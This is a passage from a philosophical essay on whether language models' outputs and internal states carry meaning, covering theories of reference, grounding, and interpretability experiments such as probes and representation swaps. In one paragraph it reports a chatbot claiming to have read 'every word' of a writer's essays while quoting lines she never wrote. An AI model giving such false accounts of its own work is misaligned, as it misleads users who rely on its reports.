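A bibliotechnist can also keep the rest of the theory but accept that a new name such as "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody, even though the ordinary words in the story about her are meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this view, though it means denying that some apparently meaningful text is meaningful. That denial is less drastic than it sounds, since a reader can take "Marion Starlight was executed" to mean that the person with these characteristics was executed. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT treats *all* names rather like descriptions. If he is right, a new name might just be shorthand for a description in old words, each with an inherited meaning.

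### Are invented names evidence of beliefs and intentions?

The problem disappears if language models have attitudes. On a standard theory, which also goes back to Kripke, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. If GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, it introduced the name in the same way as a person would. Lederman and Mahowald therefore take novel reference as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their argument has roughly these steps:

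1. The invented names refer to things.
2. A new name refers to something only if someone or something intends it to.
3. No human intention does this for the invented names.
4. So the models have intentions.

Interpretationism serves to make the conclusion believable and is not used in any of the steps. Interpretationists need only ask whether saying that the model intends "Brindle" to name the chimney explains what the model prints and predicts how it will answer further questions about Brindle.

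In an earlier draft of *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, from February 2024, Lederman and Mahowald addressed readers who are unsure about interpretationism. They argued that anyone with some confidence in the theory should become more confident that models have attitudes. We can work out by how much. Let *q* be the probability that a reader gives to interpretationism, *a* the probability that models have attitudes if it is true, and *b* the probability that they have them if it is false. Then:

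P(models have attitudes) = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

Suppose that the naming examples raise *a* from 0.5 to 0.7 and leave *q* and *b* alone, with *b* at 0.1. The results for three readers are:

| Confidence in interpretationism (*q*) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The figures are invented, but with any figures the increase is *q* times the change in *a*. A reader with little confidence in the theory should hardly change their estimate, and one who rejects it outright shouldn't change it at all unless the examples also raise *b*.

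They could raise *b* in two ways. The first is through the behaviour itself, if a model with attitudes would be more likely than one without them to invent names and use them consistently. This evidence is weak, because novels, proofs and children's games are full of sentences that introduce a name and then use it, and we would expect a system that had only learned to continue such text to do the same.

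The other way is through the four-step argument, which a follower of Searle can resist at the first or third step. He can say that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody, or that it gets its reference from people, as "A57" does. Both replies have drawbacks, but he would find either easier to accept than the claim that a program has intentions. We also observe only that readers can follow the text, not that the invented names refer, and readers could follow it on every view discussed here. For someone who rejects interpretationism, then, novel reference is weak evidence of attitudes.

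The naming examples may be better evidence of something less than an attitude. In a footnote to the 2024 draft, Lederman and Mahowald consider readers who would explain the examples by more general "representational states", and agree that the examples support these as well. To keep saying correct things about Brindle, a model has to connect the name with the right part of the picture each time the name occurs. Some of that connection is in the text on the screen, which the model processes again as it continues, and the rest would have to be in its internal states.

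## Could a language model's output have no meaning at all?

Someone who thinks that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody can still accept that the other words in a chatbot's story about her have their usual English meanings. The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye don't accept even this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue as follows:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs.
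2. Language models don't have these intentions or beliefs.
3. Therefore, the text that language models produce means nothing.

If a language model's output has no meaning, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is neither true nor false when a chatbot prints it, and only looks like a sentence. Saying that it means something would be an as-if ascription, like saying that the lawn is thirsty. The text would lack even the derived intentionality that a map has.

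### Bats and glasses

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with ambiguous sentences. Suppose a speaker called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes that an animal is stuck there, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, "bat" meant the animal when she said it, even though all her listeners thought she meant the cricket bat. Her intention seems to have determined what the word meant.

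Their next example uses ambiguous pronouns: "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will assume that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if Sita needs her red glasses to recognise anyone at a distance, it is natural to take "she" to mean Sita. If "she" and "her" can each refer to either woman, the second sentence has four readings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that only the speaker's intention can determine which reading is correct. They conclude that when a language model produces these words without such an intention, there is no fact about what it has said, and the words are strictly meaningless.

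The example shows at most that some of a chatbot's sentences lack a single definite content, not that they have no meaning. If neither woman was wearing red glasses, the sentence is false on all four readings. It therefore rules something out whichever reading is correct, which a meaningless string doesn't do.

### From some sentences to all of them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye realise that ambiguous sentences won't establish their conclusion about every sentence, so they add a more general argument:

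1. A written sentence is in itself only a series of shapes, which could mean different things in infinitely many possible languages.
2. Its meaning in an actual language depends on conventions, which are arbitrary and differ between times and places.
3. People can communicate only if they converge on the same interpretation.
4. The speaker's intentions are necessary to determine which conventions apply.

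They illustrate the last step with "There is something in the boot." In Canadian English, a boot is footwear, but in British English it can also be the storage space at the back of a car. Which variety Sita is speaking depends on what she intends, but her intention isn't enough by itself. Among Canadians in Toronto, she can't use the sentence to talk about a car, because she has no reason to think anyone will recognise what she intends.

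Every string of letters belongs to many possible languages, so something has to settle which language a given string is in, but it doesn't follow that this must be the producer's intention. We ask about Sita's intention because people actually speak both varieties of English and she could be speaking either. When a chatbot prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the only other candidates are languages that nobody speaks. The chatbot printed those words because it had processed a vast amount of English, and an English speaker is reading them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument doesn't cover all sentences unless they can show that neither fact is enough to make the string English.

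### How much of an intention does a speaker need?

Few speakers think about linguistic conventions, and a child can talk without knowing what a convention is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only *implicit* attitudes, which guide what a person does even if she can't put them into words. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and she connects both with the word "bat". If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", that is enough for her to have an implicit intention to say that an animal is stuck there.

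They argue that language models lack even this. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights, a neighbourhood in Queens, to New York University, she understands the names and remembers which train goes there. They say a language model remembers nothing about Jackson Heights and stores only information about which tokens tend to occur together. They add that nothing in its design marks its data as language, since engineers have used the same kind of network for protein structures and brain scans.

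They also argue, less convincingly, that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, so the vector can't settle which kind the model means. The model does start with the same vector, but attention then changes it to reflect the surrounding words. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes how training pushes apart the vectors for "racket" when it occurs near "tennis" and when it occurs near "din", because this improves the model's predictions. The paper also cites evidence that models distinguish fine-grained senses of words.

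A model can be in a different state for each kind of bat, and that state can affect what it prints. This doesn't mean the model intends to talk about animals, because the state might track only which words go together. But since Hattiangadi and Schoubye require so little in Sita's case, their denial that models have implicit intentions depends heavily on whether such states represent anything.

### Ersatz meaning

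People learn things from chatbots all the time, which would be surprising if the text meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by saying that readers supply an *ersatz* meaning, a substitute for the real thing. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it prints, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On their account:

1. Nothing about the chatbot makes "bat" mean the animal.
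2. The reader in effect pretends that a competent and cooperative English speaker wrote the sentence.
3. Such a speaker would have meant the animal, because the sentence would otherwise be irrelevant to the question and obviously false.
4. The reader accepts the sentence on that interpretation and so learns that bats can fly.

They compare this to finding an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window." A passer-by can't help reading it but will agree, if pressed, that the trail has no meaning.

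This account can explain why chatbots are useful. A climatologist can learn about past rainfall from tree rings although the rings aren't about rain, and a string of letters could likewise be a reliable guide to the facts without meaning anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on a chatbot themselves when, in another example, they give the average height of a five-year-old boy as 102 to 109 centimetres "according to ChatGPT".

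Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a harder time explaining mistakes. Suppose the chatbot prints "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The sentence is about Sydney and is false, and nobody would take "Sydney" to be a name for Canberra, even though that would be the most informative interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the sentence is false on its most natural interpretation, which is how they describe chatbots' "hallucinations". But the conventions of English make this interpretation natural, and a reader can get it wrong. They deny that someone who took "bat" in the chatbot's answer to mean sports equipment would, strictly speaking, have misunderstood it. Yet we would want to correct a learner of English who took "mammal" to mean "insect", whether she had read the sentence in a book or on a chatbot's screen.

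Stone and Stojnić make a similar objection using a real conversation from 2025. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was reading them, it replied that it was reading "every word", and it quoted lines she hadn't written. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call these claims false only if they have content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could instead say that the claims *would* be false if a person had written them. That reply is consistent, but they would have to rephrase every criticism of a chatbot's accuracy in this way.

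### Belonging to a speech community

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen use externalism to argue that a language model's words may refer to things. In one example, a student called Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved this, he says something false about Peano, much as someone can refer to Einstein while wrongly believing that he invented the atomic bomb. They argue that the name refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

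A language model could process the same sentence and print the same mistake. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that if the model belongs to the community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too, even without any other contact with him. They think the model looks more like Luke than like ants making patterns in the sand, because it uses language with people in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have proved that it belongs to the community.

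Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that externalism still needs intentions, since Kripke's own account of names requires them. In his example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require an implicit intention to follow the community's use, but they leave open whether language models could have one and warn against expecting more of models than of children. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that this general intention wouldn't determine which kind of bat a sentence is about, and that models don't have it anyway.

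The example of naming a pet aardvark "Napoleon" doesn't support their view as well as they think. It shows that intending to use a name in a new way can break the connection with its earlier use, but not that the connection needs a further intention when nobody is doing anything new. A language model that prints "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" isn't giving the name a new use.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to the idea that a model's text inherits meaning from its training text. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the patterns of words were also the same, a model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights and print the same strings. They conclude that models respond to patterns and not to meaning. But photocopiers don't respond to meaning either, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies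 usually mean what their originals mean.

They have a better objection to a proposal from Cappelen and Dever's earlier work. The proposal is that a name can refer to the main source of the information a system has received with that name. Suppose most of the training text containing the name "Muhammad" came from reports about a famous boxer. A bank's chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would then be referring to the boxer. The theory needs to take account of the conversation in which the name occurs.

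### Using a language that others have made

Many philosophers have asked whether language models meet the conditions for having *mental* states that are about things. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) thinks this is the wrong test of whether a model's text has meaning. He doubts that training a model to predict words gives it such states, but argues that it can still use words meaningfully because people have already given them meaning. He tests this argument against two theories of language.

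Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, thought that people who use a name share a practice of passing on information about its bearer. Producers know the bearer directly and can add new information, while consumers only use what others have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" but can still use it to refer to him. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name. On this account, the sceptics are right that models depend on people who have dealings with the world, but that dependence doesn't make the models' words meaningless.

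Evans himself required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because several things can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and mentions a proposal that later events, such as how a conversation continues, can settle what a word referred to. Suppose a chatbot printed the sentence about the red glasses and then added, "Without them she would never have recognised Maya." We could reasonably conclude that Sita was wearing the glasses, whatever the chatbot intended, if anything.

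The other theory comes from Ruth Millikan, who explains linguistic meaning by the functions of words and sentence forms. People keep using them because speakers and hearers both benefit. A declarative sentence has the function of giving the hearer a true belief, and it keeps this function even if nobody believes it. Meaning depends on the history of the form, not on the mental state behind each use. The ant's trail has no such history, because its resemblance to a sentence is a coincidence. Grindrod thinks that a language model's words do have such a history, because their usefulness to past speakers helps explain why the model produces them. He admits that the explanation differs from the human case, because it involves a massive analysis of how people have used words.

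Under Millikan's theory, the string "There is something in the boot" would have a meaning even if the model intended nothing by it. But a reader couldn't tell from the theory alone whether "boot" meant part of a car or a kind of shoe.

Grindrod also draws on a 2008 argument by the philosopher Emma Borg that speakers' intentions might explain how a convention began without having to accompany every later use of it. In 2025 she similarly held that chatbots' outputs are meaningful even though the models have no original intentionality and don't assert anything.

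### Could words get their meaning from inference?

Some philosophers think a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning, and a language model could perhaps learn that role from text alone. "And" is the easiest example. From "It is raining" and "It is cold", we can infer "It is raining and it is cold", and from that sentence we can infer either part. If a model's text follows these rules, its "and" might mean what ours does.

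Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that following the pattern isn't enough to give "and" its meaning, since an AND gate in an electrical panel has the same pattern. The pattern gives "and" its meaning only if the things it joins can be true or false, so "and" can't be the one meaningful word in an otherwise meaningless text.

They then infer that a model's "and" means nothing, because the sentences it joins don't express anything. But this assumes the conclusion of their main argument. Someone who thinks "It is raining" keeps its English meaning when printed by a chatbot can accept their point about the gate and still hold that the chatbot's "and" means *and*.

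### Do people need these intentions?

Stone and Stojnić attack the first premise more directly, by denying that it is true even of people. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but, by a slip of the tongue, says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She has said something false and will lose the point, although she didn't intend to use the word "rats." According to Stone and Stojnić, her utterance counts as the word "rats" because the unconscious process that produces her speech selected that word. They think a language model selects words in a comparable way, based on what it learned in training.

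Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the contestant still intended to speak English, and that this intention made "rats" an English word when she said it. The slip doesn't refute that claim, but it shows that people can use a word meaningfully without intending to use that particular word. This makes it harder to insist that a chatbot must intend one kind of bat.

Stone and Stojnić also argue that rules of language, not the speaker's intentions, settle what pronouns refer to. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake about Reagan's sex, even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher. A rule that pairs the pronoun with the name in the same position in the first clause seems to override her intention.

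But such rules leave some choices open. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and Stanley if she was doing something similar. The rules give a referent for each structure, but something still has to determine which structure the sentence has. For a chatbot, that could be the rest of the text or the process that produced it, and sometimes nothing may determine the structure.

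### What a sentence means and what someone says with it

Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who points to a hospital room and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor is thinking of a patient called Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. We can distinguish three things here:

- The sentence has a standing meaning in English, which anyone who knows the language understands without knowing who "she" is.
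- On this occasion, Stone and Stojnić think, it expresses an instruction about Jane, so the nurse who treats Jane has followed it.
- The doctor meant Mary.

Much of the dispute about chatbots disappears once we distinguish what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. Nobody denies that "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a standing meaning in English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that conventions determine such meanings. Most of their opponents hold that a chatbot's output is meaningful without claiming that the chatbot means anything by it. Borg denies that it asserts anything, Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether the model itself refers, and Grindrod sets aside which speech acts it performs. Cappelen and Dever are the exception, since they think that ChatGPT makes assertions and has the corresponding beliefs.

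Disagreement remains about the particular string on the screen. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it merely resembles an English sentence, as the ant's trail does, while their opponents think it is one. A further disagreement concerns sentences whose content depends on the occasion. The content of "Canberra is the capital of Australia" depends little on the occasion, but "Malik is quite tall" is true or false only relative to some group. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, he is tall for his age but short for a human being.

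Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that it is indeterminate what a language model has said with a word like "tall", except when its output is "piggy-backing" on a user's prompt. If a user asks which boys in a class of five-year-olds are tall, the question can supply the comparison group that the answer needs. The question about flying mammals should likewise be able to settle that "bat" means the animal, yet they say that nothing settles it. Most of a chatbot's text answers somebody's question, so cases in which nobody's intentions can settle its meaning will be rarer than their argument implies. In such cases, which might include the red glasses, the text has several possible meanings in English and no fact determines which one it has. Its intentionality would still be derived, from the people whose conventions limit it to those meanings.

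## Do a language model's internal states represent anything apart from our reading of them?

When a chatbot prints "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the conventions of English can give the sentence its meaning regardless of what happens inside the model. But no convention gives meaning to the numbers the model used to compute the sentence. Users never see them, no developer decided what any of them should stand for, and people don't use them to communicate with one another.

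In an ordinary program, people decide what the internal states stand for. Engineers agreed that the pattern 01000011 stands for "C", and a programmer who writes payroll software decides which stored number is whose salary. In a language model, people choose the list of tokens and read the finished text, but training determines almost everything in between. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model's vectors aren't arbitrary or conventional, as the symbols in older AI programs were, because statistical patterns in language shape them.

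People could still adopt an internal state as a sign. Suppose a company finds a pattern that appears whenever its chatbot is about to write insecure code, and connects it to a warning light. The pattern then signals insecure code to the company's engineers, as the brown lawn signalled that the gardener was away. It would have this derived content only from the day the company installed the light. Whether the pattern represented anything before then is a question about the model, which researchers have ways to investigate.

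### Reading a state and then changing it

Millière and Buckner illustrate the usual method with an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", because the subject is "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". Researchers test in two steps whether some internal pattern represents the subject as plural.

First, they train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the subject's number off the internal state. They give it states from sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, and then test it on new sentences. In a toy version, the state is just two numbers, (3, 1), and the probe doubles the first, subtracts the second and gives the verdict "plural" if the result is positive:

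2 × 3 − 1 = 5, so the verdict is "plural".

Second, they change the state. Here they could move it to (−1, 3), which alters it only along the line that the probe measures:

2 × (−1) − 3 = −5, so the verdict is "singular".

If the model now prefers "is", it was using the feature the probe detected. The same principle applies to real states, which contain thousands of numbers.

Finding information in a model's internal states isn't enough to show that they represent anything, because the information may make no difference to what the model does. A tree's rings, for example, carry information about rainfall that the tree never uses. Researchers have tested whether a model uses information about grammatical number. When they erased it from the model's states, the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects.

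### A board that the transcripts never showed

In the classic experiment of this kind, from 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves at any point therefore depend on the colours of the discs, which the lists don't include.

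As Millière and Buckner recount, probes could nevertheless read the state of the board from the model's internal states. When researchers altered those states to flip one disc, the model's prediction changed to fit the altered board, even though that board had never occurred in the game. So the model contained a structure that matched the board, and its success at predicting legal moves depended on the match. The Nonzero essay's example of three animals plotted by speed and lethality showed only that such a structure can exist.

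However, later work suggests that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, and there is no evidence that it plays out future moves in advance. Othello is also a closed world, in which the list of moves determines every fact about the board. A language model has no comparable way to work out from a list of words how many legs a spider has.

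### Swapping a spider for an ant

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a large set of experiments on the company's own Claude models. They looked for internal patterns that make a model likelier to say a particular word, whether or not it ends up saying it. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

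1. For a given layer, calculate how a tiny change to the model's state would alter its state at the final layer, both at that point in the text and at later points.
2. Average the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix, J = average of ∂(final state)/∂(state at this layer).
3. Combine J with the model's last step, which turns the final state into a score for every token.

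The result is a direction for each token. Moving the state in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. Averaging separates this general tendency from the direction's effect in any one context.

One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "8". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the middle layers with the lens. They then measured how much of the state lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed to "6".

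They repeated this with 50 questions that depend on an unstated intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement ranked first in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction might simply contain a little of "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. The animal swap took effect earlier in the model's layers, by a median of about 17 per cent. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and works out the number of legs from it.

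A further experiment tested whether one pattern could serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the ones for China. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed most often when the lens had detected the original word only weakly, and it worked especially poorly for number words.

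The researchers also found that the same pattern can matter for one task and not for another. They gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The swap changed the model's answer to "French" when they asked what language a passage was in, and from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the lens found the name of the language about equally often in every task, though the swap affected only some of the tasks.

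Anthropic studied its own Claude models, so outside checks are valuable. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of language models. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), he reports that he replicated the original paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer, but is less sure about the finer details.

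### Who chose the label?

Suppose a researcher finds a unit in an image-recognition network that becomes active whenever a picture contains a dog's snout, and labels it "dog snout". Cappelen and Dever object that the label comes from the researcher, so the detected pattern is not by itself a representation. They hold that ChatGPT has beliefs, but they deny that studying a model's mechanisms can reveal its mental states.

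The label researchers give a probe can be wrong. In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that were supposed to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. According to Millière and Buckner, these probes did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they had been trained on. A probe labelled "true" might have been detecting something like "is a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia".

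Gurnee and colleagues found a related problem when they built a second kind of detector for the unstated steps, by averaging the model's states over prompts that pointed to the same thing in different ways. They split each detected pattern into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the lens part fixed. So a detector can find a pattern that correlates with China even though the model barely uses most of it to answer questions about China.

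Interventions can answer part of Cappelen and Dever's objection. If "spider" were only a label we had given an internal pattern, we would have no reason to expect that replacing that pattern with the one labelled "ant" would change the model's answer from eight legs to six. The labels led to a prediction that could fail, and it did fail in many trials. Researchers also have less freedom in choosing these labels than in the snout example, because the lens labels each pattern with the token that the pattern promotes.

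Under that constraint, a token is at best an approximate label, because a model's own categories needn't match its vocabulary. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, also in the *External commentary*, note that "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may each have a token of their own, while "sheepdog" may have none.

Even a pattern with the right causal role might represent nothing. If a clockmaker swaps a gear for one with more teeth, the hands move at a different speed, as she predicted, but neither gear is about anything. Millière and Buckner make the same point about language models, arguing that probing and intervention together don't show that a pattern can be correct or incorrect. The experiments also don't settle whether the pattern concerns spiders or only the word "spider". But when researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big", and swapping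 it for "long" made the model print the Chinese word for "long". The pattern therefore isn't tied to one language's word, though it might still be tied to what the English and Chinese words have in common as pieces of text.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have any meaning of their own, and called this the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that each entry leads to more signs you can't read. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models face the same problem with vectors in place of symbols. Training relates vectors to other vectors, and it isn't obvious how any of them comes to be about something in the world, such as a spider.

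Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a story from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistics of the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its messages may seem sensible, but it has no idea that one of the signals is about coconuts. Many people conclude that the messages mean something only to the castaways. Coelho Mollo and Millière resist the parallel conclusion that a language model's outputs mean something only to the people who read them.

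They begin by separating five things that researchers call "grounding". For the word "dog", these are:

- referential grounding, which connects the word with dogs;
- sensorimotor grounding, which connects it with stored perceptions and movements, such as what a dog looks like;
- relational grounding, which connects it with other words, such as "pet" and "furry";
- communicative grounding, by which two speakers make sure that they are using it for the same thing;
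- epistemic grounding, which connects it with entries in a store of facts.

Only the first solves the problem. A stored picture of a dog is another representation, and we can ask what makes it a picture of a *dog*. Other words and stored facts raise the same question, and two speakers can't agree on what a word refers to unless words can already refer to things. A camera isn't enough either, because the model turns the image into vectors, and something still has to make those vectors about the apple in front of the camera. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world.

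Coelho Mollo and Millière combine a causal connection with a function, much as Dretske did for the rat. The causal connection runs from spiders to people who have seen them, then to what those people write, and then to the model's states. But a causal connection isn't enough, as tree rings show. The state also needs the function of carrying information about spiders. They think training can supply this function because it keeps internal states that contribute to success.

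What a state's function concerns then depends largely on what counts as success in training. Suppose that most sentences on the web beginning "Bats are completely" continue with "blind". During pretraining, "blind" is the right prediction, although bats can see. Pretraining rewards predicting what people wrote, so on its own it seems to give states a function that concerns only text. In posttraining, however, raters may prefer true answers. A state that survives posttraining because it leads to true statements about bats has a function that concerns bats.

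### Does the answer work?

Raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they share the mistake about bats, posttraining will favour states that lead to it, and the function of those states is more accurately described as tracking the raters' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer therefore works best where raters are knowledgeable or can check the facts. On other topics, a model's states might function only to track what people find convincing.

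Timing is another difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished model with its base model and found that the patterns their lens detects were already present, and already affecting the model's output, before posttraining. If only posttraining can give a state a function that concerns the world, a pattern might begin to represent spiders without any change in how it affects the model's answers. That is possible, since functions depend on history and a feature that arose for one reason can persist for another. But if the base model already answered questions about spiders correctly, the raters would have had little to correct. Someone who defends this answer needs evidence that posttraining helped to preserve the particular pattern, which the swapping experiments weren't designed to provide.

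*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the more general doubt that, if referential grounding only explains why language models succeed, they might be just as successful without it. In one sense they could be. Wheeler's accidental duplicate of a language model would print the same text as the original, but its states would have no functions because it was never trained. On a theory like Coelho Mollo and Millière's, however, the training history explains why a model has those states at all, and it sets the standard by which they can be wrong. Grounding, on such a theory, is not an extra component that makes the model work better.

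### What would count as a mistake inside the model?

Millière and Buckner describe a test for misrepresentation. Suppose that a sentence has a singular subject but the model chooses a plural verb. Researchers can then:

1. apply the probe to see whether the internal state has the subject down as plural;
2. if it does, change the state to singular and leave everything else alone;
3. see whether the model now chooses the right verb.

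If it does, the original error probably came from a false representation of the subject. If the probe's output was already "singular", the state was correct and the error arose later in the calculation. We make the same distinction when we ask whether a driver ran out of petrol because her gauge was wrong or because she ignored a correct reading.

A similar test could apply to facts about the world. Suppose a prompt describes an ant, the lens finds "spider", and the model answers "eight". If replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "six", the model had the wrong animal. The Anthropic experiment did the reverse, putting "ant" into a state that had matched the prompt. If the state's function is to track which animal is in question, the researchers made it misrepresent the animal, as a magnet can make a compass point the wrong way. If it has no such function, they only changed some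 numbers inside the model, which changed its output.

Functions also help explain how a representation can be wrong, a problem Millière and Buckner illustrate with a frog. Flies cause a certain state in the frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent "fly or bee" and never be wrong, but if its function is to detect flies, it is wrong about the bee. Even so, a function may not determine a single label. Training that rewards a model for right answers about spiders will usually reward it equally for right answers about web-spinning animals, so the training history may not favour "spider" over "web-spinner". A researcher who labels the pattern with one of these is being more precise than the evidence allows, and to that extent the "dog snout" objection still stands.

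### Does the function come from the trainers?

People chose the model's training text, ranked its answers and decided when to stop training, so perhaps any function that training produces comes from them, as a fuel gauge's function comes from its designers. Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions might assign functions in some artificial systems.

The makers' intentions determine what the gauge represents. If they had decided that the needle should show how much room was left in the tank, the same position would have meant something different. Nobody made such a decision about the spider pattern, which existed before anyone looked for it and would have the same function if we called it something else. That function also doesn't have to be what the trainers wanted. If they hoped to reward accuracy but actually rewarded confidence, training selected states for producing confident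 answers.

Someone could object that people can give a thing its function without knowing how it works. Suppose a manufacturer who can't design a fuel gauge wires up thousands at random and keeps the one whose needle follows the fuel. The needle's function is still derived from him, even though he doesn't understand the wiring, because he wanted something for drivers to read. A company likewise keeps a language model because people want its answers. The rat is different because food is good for it whatever the experimenter thinks, while a high-ranking answer counts as a success for the model only because people preferred it.

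The objection shows that the model's states serve human purposes, but this doesn't make their content derived. A guide dog serves its owner's purposes, and its trainer decided what to reward, but its perception of a kerb doesn't get its content from anyone's interpretation. The comparison is imperfect because the dog could see kerbs before anyone trained it. Still, although the raters' preferences helped cause the spider pattern, nobody had used it as a sign or taken any attitude to what it stands for before researchers read it. If a history of selection is enough to fix content, the pattern's content doesn't depend on anyone using it.

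### Representation without a user or a mind

On this account, "The pattern represents a spider" could be literally true even if no researcher had ever looked at the pattern. Its truth wouldn't imply that the model believes or experiences anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't addressing whether language models understand language or have mental properties. They still call the meaning they are looking for "intrinsic", by which they mean that it doesn't depend on outside interpreters.

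A state like the spider pattern doesn't clearly fit any of Searle's three categories. It isn't derived, because nobody uses it to mean anything, and it isn't as-if, because the ascription is true. Searle reserves intrinsic intentionality for mental states, which he thinks must be at least potentially conscious, and the experiments don't show that the pattern meets that requirement.

Humans have this gap too. Our brains keep track of our posture without our being able to say how, and cognitive scientists often describe the states involved as representations. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude. When it continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties made no difference.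 When they asked how long a line was, numbers did appear in the lens and the model answered "46", which the same swap changed to "65".

Searle could respond by denying that these states represent anything. In his later work he held that functions depend on observers. On this view, hearts pump blood whether or not anyone observes them, but pumping is their function only relative to our interest in survival. If he is right, the spider pattern has effects and a history but no function of its own, and so no standard by which it could be wrong. But explanations by selection don't seem to depend on our interests. Hearts exist because earlier hearts kept animals alive, which would be true even if nobody had cared about survival.

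Alternatively, we can separate two ideas that Searle's "intrinsic" combines: being about something without help from users, and belonging to a mind. The two-question test for sorting ascriptions checks only for the first, so the spider pattern's aboutness could be intrinsic by that test even if the pattern is no more mental than the state that keeps a person upright. Showing that the pattern is part of a belief would take further evidence, for instance that the model uses it consistently across conversations and combines it with goals to decide what to do.

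## What makes intentionality intrinsic, and do people have it in a way that language models cannot?

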